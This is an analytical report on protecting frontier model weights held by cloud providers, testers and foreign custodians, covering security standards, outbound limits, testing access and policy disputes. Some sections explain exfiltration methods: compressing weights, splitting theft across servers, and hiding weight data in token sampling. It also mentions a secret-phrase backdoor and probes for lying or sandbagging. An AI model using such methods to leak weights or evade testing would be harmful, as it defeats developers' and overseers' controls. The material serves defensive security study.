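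### Physical attacks

Since 2025, researchers have published physical attacks that defeat some of the protections in current processors. These attacks matter more for custody than for most uses of this hardware, because the developer is worried about the custodian itself, which has the machine in its own building, unobserved, for as long as it likes. A bank that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company, for example, is worried mainly about hackers and curious administrators.

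Intel and AMD have replied that they do not promise protection against attacks of this kind. This is consistent with the industry's aim as the Confidential Computing Consortium describes it, in a passage quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic: to make access to protected data no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is viable depends on the value of what it would obtain. A state might well go to such trouble for a frontier model, though few people would for a company's payroll records. RAND's requirement that hardware at the top two levels resist physical attack therefore exceeds what Intel and AMD promise.

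OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem, and Help Net Security points to the limit that is hardest to work around, which is that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key. When researchers or victims discover a compromise, the maker can revoke the affected certificates and the broker can refuse that hardware. This does not protect weights that the custodian has already decrypted outside the protected environment, where no renewal rule applies. For the most valuable models, developers therefore need guards, cameras and inspectors around the machine even when its memory is encrypted.

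## Buildings, networks and staff that guard the weights

A custodian that cannot read a protected chip's memory still controls the chip's building, network connection and maintenance staff. The security needed for these depends on who might try to steal the weights, and is usually described using the five security levels from the 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute.

### Five levels of attacker

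Each level names the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the scale as follows:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means the best intelligence services
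- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

The attackers at SL4 and SL5 are much the same organisations, and the main difference is how badly they want the file.

The scale is hard to apply at its top level, SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that more than 20 specialists helped to draw up, points out that no commercial testing firm can fully simulate a highly resourced state. A claim to have reached SL5 therefore rests more on the design of the defences than on a record of surviving attacks.

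When several custodians hold copies of a model's weights, the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. If a developer guards its own building to SL4 but sends a usable copy to an SL2 data centre, the weights are protected only to SL2.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) sets out requirements for the top level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI developers, government and data centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design. It assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

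The central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that contains every system with direct access to a protected model's weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings happen inside it. The enclaves sit within a larger SL5 network, where staff and AI models can write code and run experiments without direct access to the weights. This larger network has no connection to the outside world.

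Each enclave must be in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different sites, but no network link may join them directly. Anything too large for an enclave's outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media, much as Vox says o3 reached Los Alamos. An enclave may run only software that is on an approved list and has been tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding in enclaves, so an engineer cannot try out commands at a terminal there.

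Developers may want to train one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make this infeasible and speculatively suggest carrying the updates between buildings once a day. They leave open whether any long-distance cable can be secured against a state. For the less sensitive links between facilities in the larger network, they require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

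The buildings follow American rules for rooms where intelligence officers handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, generally without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden. Because a computer's emissions can reveal what it is processing, the racks that hold the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

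The draft also covers the links between accelerators, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out of their design, and requires the chips to encrypt everything they send one another. It warns that even with approved software, an attacker who controls the host computer might run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data, so the chips would have to check the sequence as well as each step. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor for memory isolation.

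Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights. The company repeats its background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. However, a company can only consult sources that private employers may legally use, and according to the draft, this is probably not enough to catch a spy without a government's help.

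Few third-party custodians could meet this standard. It allows no publicly accessible systems, so a cloud region that sells a model to the public could not qualify, while a classified laboratory with a closed network might come much closer. The draft also does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens, who would make up most of the staff of a custodian abroad. It lets the company's own security chief certify the building, which the draft lists as a doubtful point, and a developer would want assurance from someone outside the custodian as well.

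### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An outbound limit is useful because it still works after other defences have failed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that an attacker who has taken over every computer in the enclave still can't send data any faster. The time needed to copy out a file is easy to calculate:

time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

Transferring a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

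| Outbound limit | One terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |

The last two columns draw on *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which estimates from tests on small models that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times and cut the theft from months to days. Those ratios assume weights stored at two bytes each, so a file the developer has already compressed would shrink by less. Even so, a security team should base its limit on the smallest useful version of the model, not on the size of the file on its drives.

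A limit of one megabit per second lets out about 20,000 English words per second. If demand were even over the day, some 360,000 people could each receive 5,000 words a day. That would be enough for a ministry or a laboratory, but not for a popular public service, particularly one that also produced images or speech. The SL5 draft does not set a figure. It assumes that the model is much larger than the output that must leave, and suggests keeping some of the output inside, such as the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

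The limit also has to apply to the total across all servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own allowance of one megabit per second, the attacker could copy the whole terabyte in 13 minutes. Custody by several parties creates the same problem. If ten custodians each had a limit of one megabit per second, an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days. No single custodian would see more than a tenth of the theft. A developer therefore has to add up the allowances of all its custodians and compare their traffic records.

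A limit on outbound network data mainly delays a thief, which helps little if nobody is looking for a leak. It also doesn't stop a person who walks out with a drive. Under the SL5 standard, large transfers go on physical media, so drives sometimes leave the building for legitimate reasons. Security there depends heavily on the rule that two people must approve such operations.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

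A custodian that serves customers has to send them the model's answers, and an attacker who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software uses a random number to pick one. If the attacker replaces the random number with data from the weights, the choice of tokens encodes that data. For example, when two tokens are equally likely, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The answer still reads naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text is unlikely to catch it.

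Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the server's choice of each token. The server must generate its random numbers from a fixed starting value, called a seed. A separate, trusted machine then runs the question and answer through the same model with the same seed, and works out which token an honest server would have picked at each point. Checking takes less computation than answering because the machine can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

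Honest servers do not always agree, because small rounding differences between runs can tip a near-tie either way. The checker therefore scores how plausible each choice is, given normal rounding, and flags answers that stray too far. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can exploit only the small variation that rounding allows.

The researchers tested this on four openly published models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output to carry stolen data without being detected, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte of answers a day, they calculate that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. Their paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, and the difference would matter a good deal to whoever investigates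 the alarms.

This is a promising result, but the models were far smaller than frontier ones. Compression would also make theft faster, since a file 16 times smaller would take less than two weeks to smuggle out instead of 200 days. The checking machine also needs its own copy of the weights. A dishonest custodian that runs both the server and the checker can ignore the alarm, so the checker is most useful against outside intruders or when the developer controls it. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models that reveal their weights as part of their intended behaviour.

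### A device built only to hold weights

In an agenda published in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues propose replacing much of this apparatus with a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. The device would accept questions and return answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights.

Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that work on this principle. A trusted execution environment, by contrast, is part of a general-purpose computer and depends on dozens of other components, any of which might have a flaw. The SWM would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its memory would hold the weights in one area and questions and answers in another, with fixed pathways between them that could not carry the weights out. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations,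 and the device would erase its contents if somebody tried to open it. Before sending the weights, the developer would use attestation to check that the module was genuine.

Such a module would suit third-party custody very well, because the custodian could own it and keep it in its own building without being able to read what was inside. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could also use these modules to verify each other's promises about where a model is and who may run it.

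By one estimate, the complete module (SWM) is "likely several years away" from production. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by a state would alone take 18 months to four years to develop. A bank's device contains a fairly simple circuit, whereas an SWM would need something close to a full AI accelerator, and the agenda's goal is to keep the loss of performance below about 10%. A frontier model also needs many accelerators at once, which would require either a very large sealed box or several boxes with protected links between them. The specialists ranked the SWM eighth among their priorities by importance, but it was not among their ten most cost-effective.

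Gekker and colleagues say that even a perfect module would not solve the problem of someone imitating a model from its answers. They suggest giving out less detail with each answer, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

### What companies say about shared platforms

Until such devices exist, most third-party copies will remain in commercial data centres. Developers have published more about the protection they want there than about what they already have. According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI accelerators, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments to protect data while a machine processes it. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it into regular service on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing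 the same on AWS.

This work is still in progress, which suggests that many weights on these platforms do not yet have the full protection. The agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Operators have to manage keys for very large numbers of machines, and find faults and investigate break-ins without being allowed to see the machines' memory.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that every application reach a model through a narrow, hardened interface with defences against exfiltration (copying the weights out). It also calls for systems that find weights stored in the wrong place, which would help with the forgotten backups that Pattern Labs and Anthropic worry about. An outsider cannot learn from the paper which of these recommendations Google applies to a model on a given server. Amazon's description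 of Bedrock likewise does not specify which Amazon staff could read the weights.

Companies have a fair reason to disclose little about their defences, since the details would help an attacker. But this leaves outsiders to argue about the security of cloud copies with very little evidence.

### Whether cloud executives count as insiders

One such argument concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy had its own security standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company's use of cloud providers broke this standard. His argument has five premises:

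1. Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.
2. Espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft fall under this promise. The policy made an exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, but Habryka thought that if these three companies qualified, too many others would as well. It made another exception for "sophisticated insiders", which he took to mean people who work for Anthropic.
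3. All three companies keep Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the number of regions in which they offer the model.
4. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to one of these machines. It could also doctor the access logs, and Anthropic would have little means of finding out.
5. With that much access, a competent team could extract the weights. As evidence he cited the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends many protections that are not standard in data centres.

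Habryka objected that Anthropic's policy promised something the company was probably not doing. He did not think the company was being reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, and that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, dealt with the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the update excluded this threat. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employed them, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams for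 stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft at the current level of AI capabilities.

The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, but it did not say whose employees could be insiders. Habryka had expected 50 to 100 people to be exempt, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the definition was about access to systems, which a technician can have without being authorised to access the weights themselves.

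Karnofsky later said that the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist did include partners' employees who had physical access but no authorisation. He had the impression that the company was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details. The disagreement then shifted from what a word meant to how secure the hardware was. Another participant cited Amazon's claim that its Nitro system keeps Amazon's own staff out. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs.

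Habryka had the better case on the wording. Few readers would guess that a promise to resist corporate espionage left out executives at the companies holding the weights. Karnofsky's doubts about motive don't change that, because the policy listed kinds of attacker regardless of how likely each was to try. The technical premises are less certain, and neither side offered evidence about the machines that run Claude. Nitro makes it implausible that an executive could simply walk in and log on, but a patient team with the right equipment could plausibly succeed, given the published attacks on protected processors.

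Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud companies, choose a different word, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed much more than a definition. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

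Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document that describes its measures for security and other risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now has to make a good argument for its decisions but also judges whether the argument is good. A custodian or government that wants to know whether Anthropic intends to protect its weights from its own cloud providers would now look in the roadmap, which Anthropic can presumably revise more easily than the policy.

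## What access outside testers need

Developers also give access to outside testers, who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before a model's release. Testers include specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Testers can miss dangers if they have too little access, but giving them a lot of access adds another route by which the weights could leak.

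*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides a decision about access into three parts: which part of the model to share, what people may do with it, and which group of people may do so. This helps with custody because a developer can let a tester do things such as train the model further without letting the tester see the weights.

### Three degrees of access

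Testers usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what each includes.

With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads answers but cannot see the model's internal calculations. The developer may still give the tester much more than the public gets, such as a model with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off, the model's reasoning text, or a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. These let the tester check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and whether a poor answer comes from inability or from a refusal. But no tester can try every question. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains a secret phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such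 phrases, so a tester will not find the right one by guessing.

Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internal values. It can include log-probabilities, which show, on a log scale, the probability the model assigned to each token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text the tester supplies, the tester can add them up for that answer and get its probability in one run. This covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning on the tester's own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

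Log-probabilities also reveal part of the model's design. A model's last layer might turn an internal list of 8,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens. Those scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, so someone who collects enough of them can work out the length of the list. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack of this kind as a reason for caution.

White-box access lets testers see and change a model's activations, the intermediate results inside it, and use its gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a number in the calculation changes slightly. Gradients can guide the search for a secret phrase, but they don't guarantee that testers will find it. Testers can also train a small program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that accompany lying or deliberate underperformance. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have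 revealed harmful behaviour in openly published models that questioning alone did not reveal, but as of January 2026 outside testers had not tried these methods on closed models. Closed models work on the same principles, so it is reasonable to expect similar benefits, but nobody has shown them publicly.

### Whether a tester must hold a copy

None of these tests requires the tester to store the weights. The tests involve running the model, reading its internal values and sometimes altering it, all of which can happen on the developer's machines. Even the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose lists activations, gradients and fine-tuning, but not the weights file.

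*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows these levels but describes the top one as including the weights. A developer could therefore agree to "white-box access" under the first description while a tester expects much more under the second.

The RUSI paper also gives an example of a model leaking after outsiders received copies. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta protected LLaMA less than developers protect today's closed models, but a single careless or dishonest recipient could leak those too.

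A developer can instead invite testers to its premises. It can screen them, escort them and keep their devices off its network, as other industries do with auditors. The weights never move, and the tester can work closely with the engineers who know the model. But the developer can watch the tests. It might learn the questions and train the next model to pass them, or end a visit that is going badly. Travel and supervision also make this arrangement expensive for a test that lasts weeks.

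Testing through a remote interface is easier to repeat. The simplest interface returns log-probabilities or activations along with the model's answers. For white-box work, running the tester's program beside the weights and sending back only the results is better, because activations are large. If each of a model's 100 layers produces 16,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 3.2 gigabytes. Sending that much data at one megabit per second, the outbound limit used as an example earlier, would take about seven hours, while a probe's output for the same text could be a single number.

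A tester's program that can read the weights could leak them by hiding them in its results. The developer must therefore either inspect the program, which reveals the tester's methods, or restrict it to approved operations, which limits what the tester can try. The draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding near the weights, which would make exploratory testing particularly slow.

Even approved operations can reveal information about a model's weights. The single unit in the first section multiplied its two inputs by weights of 0.5 and −1. Its gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each input, are also 0.5 and −1, so a tester who sees the gradients learns the weights. This is far harder in a real model, which has many layers, but Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might allow a tester to recover parts of a model, possibly even its weights. Limiting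 the number and precision of the values returned would reduce this risk but make the test somewhat less informative.

The tester has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer will release. With attestation, the hardware could sign a hash of the weights during the test and again after release, so that the tester could compare the two. A difference would show that the test results may no longer apply, though it would not prove bad faith, since developers often keep changing a model right up to release. A tester without a copy of the weights also depends on continued permission, which the developer's government may influence. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports in 2026 that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers.

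The last option is a neutral site run by neither the developer nor the tester. The developer would send encrypted weights, the tester would send its questions, and protected hardware would run the model on those questions without revealing the weights to the tester or the questions to the developer. This suits cases where both have secrets, such as a government with classified questions about weapons, or treaty inspectors who distrust the developer's machines. But it creates another copy of the weights and another custodian, and the site would need enough protected accelerators to run a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale, and that secure enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

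A remote interface with deep access therefore seems the best choice for most tests. The case for moving the weights is strongest when the test questions are more sensitive than the model, and few testers outside government have questions that sensitive.

### How RUSI's taskforce rated the risks

The RUSI paper, published in May 2026, examines what each kind of access puts at risk. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025, and on 39 experts from developers, testing organisations, governments and universities, among others. Google supported the project, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. It covers only closed models and private testers, not access by government regulators or law enforcement.

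The taskforce identified seven security risks:

- theft of the model, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on its answers
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one
- manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger
- jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, in which an attacker steals a tester's login
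- access persistence, in which a tester's access continues after it should have ended

The paper treats an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others. The summary lists six types of access, later chapters list seven, and the ratings matrix has eight rows because it splits some types further. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly.

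| Risk | Questions and answers | Reading model internals | Changing model internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
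| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. For a developer worried mainly about theft of the weights, the ability to read the internals matters more, because it is the only one of these four kinds of access with a high rating for theft. A tester who needs to fine-tune a model can often do so without reading its internals, by sending data to an interface that keeps the altered weights on the developer's machines.

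The paper's medium rating for theft through computing infrastructure looks too low. The paper bases this rating on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or power use. But a tester with full access to ordinary servers could probably copy the weights, as the technician in the first section could. The rating makes more sense for someone who sees only the server's specifications, which the paper puts in the same category as full access.

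The ratings are the experts' judgements, and the paper calls them indicative. Few incidents involving testers are public, and most of the paper's examples come from other settings, such as stolen logins for a sales chatbot. The matrix also has no column for what a tester could find with each type of access. A developer that used only the matrix could see a reason to refuse every request, which is the opposite of what Hurel and colleagues want.

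### Who provides the safeguards

For each risk in another table, the taskforce lists technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigns them to the developer or to both sides.

The developer is responsible for every technical safeguard. Those against theft include trusted execution environments, watermarks in the model's output, workspaces that block file exports, hardware security keys for logging in, and credentials that expire automatically.

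Both sides share nearly all the procedural safeguards, including logging and reviewing sessions, screening staff, training them in security, and closing accounts when a test ends. The exception is capability reconstruction, where the developer alone approves access on a need-to-know basis and reviews the pattern of questions.

The contractual safeguards are all joint and include destroying data after a test, a ban on collecting the model's answers to train an imitation of it, prompt notice of a breach, and a check of the tester's security before access begins. Testers would also have to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and in return would get legal protection for good-faith research.

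The table lists no safeguard as the tester's responsibility alone, although the paper's summary suggests that some would be. This is odd for measures only the tester can carry out, such as storing transcripts safely on its own computers. Making such a duty joint could leave the two sides arguing about fault after a leak. The table also has no row for manipulation, one of the risks for which the matrix gives its highest rating, though its entry on jailbreaks recommends that developers isolate fine-tuning from other systems.

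### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise outside testers "appropriate" access, which may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not define what a tester can see under each of these. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each, but the levels are their own interpretation and the European Commission has not adopted them.

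| | AL1: best practice | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers, reasoning text, versions from during training, a helpful-only version, and control over safety filters | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, and the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and token scores, more flexible fine-tuning, and the filters themselves |
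| Information | Topics in the training data, hidden instructions, available tools, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Detailed test methods and settings for tools | Contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, and rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

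Practice has fallen short even of AL1. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given more than 20 working days. They consider AL2 clearly feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. This seems right, since testers can get AL2 access through an interface without the weights being moved. The release schedule is more likely than security to be the obstacle, and a developer in a hurry could partly make up for a short test by giving deeper access.

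The Code mainly concerns testers whom the developer engages. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to hand over documents and information about a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these powers apply from August 2026.

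Article 92 doesn't mention weights. Its phrase about technical means is broad enough that the Commission could argue for access to the weights, and a developer would probably reply that an interface running the Commission's tests is enough. The developer would have the better argument in most cases, for the reasons above. That argument would be weaker if the Commission suspected the developer of showing its testers a different model from the one on sale.

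### The American testing agreements

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute.

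NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of unreleased models. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across government may take part. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the new agreements call for such versions. NIST describes this only as a common practice, so it is unclear whether the three companies must supply them.

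These versions are more dangerous to lose than the public ones, because a thief would not have to remove the safeguards. But NIST's announcement does not specify who hosts the models during a test or whether developers transfer any weights. Reuters writes that developers "hand over" versions of their models, which could mean either a file or a login. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. The government might install the weights on its own closed network, as Los Alamos did with o3, which would make CAISI or another agency a custodian. Alternatively, cleared staff might use a protected service run by the developer or a cloud company, in which case the agency would only be a user.

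A presidential order the following month, Executive Order 14409, created a second route. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government access before release, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats. If these are calendar days, the maximum is about 21 working days, which is close to the European minimum. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the order leaves the details, including safeguards for model weights, to be settled later.

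The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government reviews closed models under agreed security terms and that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the details of a secure test secret, but disclosing whether the government stores the weights would not help a thief much.

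The order also allows "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use these models early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing these partners. A partner that logs in to the developer's service adds little risk to the weights, but one that runs the model on its own premises needs the same protections as any other custodian.

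## Storing weights abroad before an agreement on access is signed

Unlike most testers, a foreign government that wants to run a closed model on its own territory needs a copy of the weights there. Negotiating who may use the model, and for what, can take many months. The developer could shorten the wait by storing an encrypted copy in the host country during the talks and keeping the key at home until the two governments sign. Under this arrangement, called pre-agreement storage, the custodian in the host country holds the encrypted file but has no access to the model and has not been promised any.

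An escrow agent also keeps a copy that it may not use, but the parties have already agreed on when the agent must release it. *What is AI escrow?*, by Codekeeper, which sells the service, describes a contract between a depositor, a beneficiary and a neutral agent. The contract lists the events that allow a release, such as the depositor's bankruptcy. If one occurs, the beneficiary asks for the files, the depositor has time to object, and the agent then delivers them. The beneficiary may use the files to keep its systems running but does not own them. With pre-agreement storage, no event entitles the host to the key. The host gets it only through a future agreement, which either government can refuse to sign.

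A licence from the developer gives permission to use the model now, so a hospital that has one can start as soon as its machines are ready. An export licence is a government's permission to make a shipment. A company can be allowed to ship chips to a country without being allowed to run a particular model on them.

These differences matter most when talks fail. A host that thinks of the stored file as an escrow deposit may then expect the key, while the developer expects the file back.

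### The case for storing early

The argument for early storage has three premises:

1. An encrypted copy is useless to anyone who lacks the key.
2. Having the copy in place early saves time after signature.
3. The developer can withhold the key until then.

If all three are true, the developer risks nothing and the host gets a head start.

Storing an encrypted copy of the weights abroad makes later theft easier by removing much of the protection that a limit on the rate of outbound data provides, even though the copy is useless at delivery without the key. Before the shipment, a thief has to get both the key and the encrypted file out of the developer's building, and the limit can make the file take months to leave. Once the thief can reach a copy abroad, only the key has to leave, and its 32 bytes take about a quarter of a millisecond to send even at one megabit per second. The risk exists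 even if the custodian is honest, because someone may steal the copy from the custodian.

The risk of someone stealing the key also accumulates over time. If it were 2% a year (an invented figure), it would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, over five years.

The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the exported copy with a key that it uses for nothing else. Nobody needs that key until the agreement is signed, so it can stay in a sealed device in a safe, disconnected from any network, where it is much harder to steal than on a server in daily use. Quantum computers are a smaller concern. The best quantum method known for searching for a key would make a 256-bit key roughly as strong as a 128-bit key, which still has far too many possibilities to try.

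The host can't tell what it has received. An encrypted frontier model looks the same as an encrypted old one or a terabyte of random digits. A hash can show that the file hasn't changed since delivery, but not that it contains the promised model. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) quotes the consultant Jesse Marks on a similar difficulty with data embassies, in which one state keeps its data on another's territory. Marks calls it "a big ask" for a host to accept sensitive computing that it can't see and doesn't own.

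### How much time early storage saves

A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, while a courier with a drive might need a day or two. Approving the site, the hardware and the staff takes much longer than either.

AI chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) give an idea of how long approvals take. The American and Emirati governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. According to EnterpriseAM, the resulting change in export rules was published 14 months later. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes the previous licensing process for American companies as laborious, often delayed and potentially months long.

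Early delivery helps with things that are slow to make and ship. In August 2026 Greg Jasmin, an executive at Khazna Data Centers, told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026) that construction of a huge campus near Abu Dhabi had continued through the war in the region. He explained that hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in weatherproof storage at the site when the disruption began. Jasmin's company had customers to reassure, but his explanation makes sense because a missing electrical transformer takes much longer to replace than a missing file, which a developer can copy again in an afternoon.

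A stored model also goes out of date. Codekeeper warns that AI systems change too often for manual deposits to be reliable. It has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells a daily updating service, but the same problem would affect a model sent in January for an agreement signed in July. If the developer had released a better model by then, the host would want that one, and the early shipment would have saved no time.

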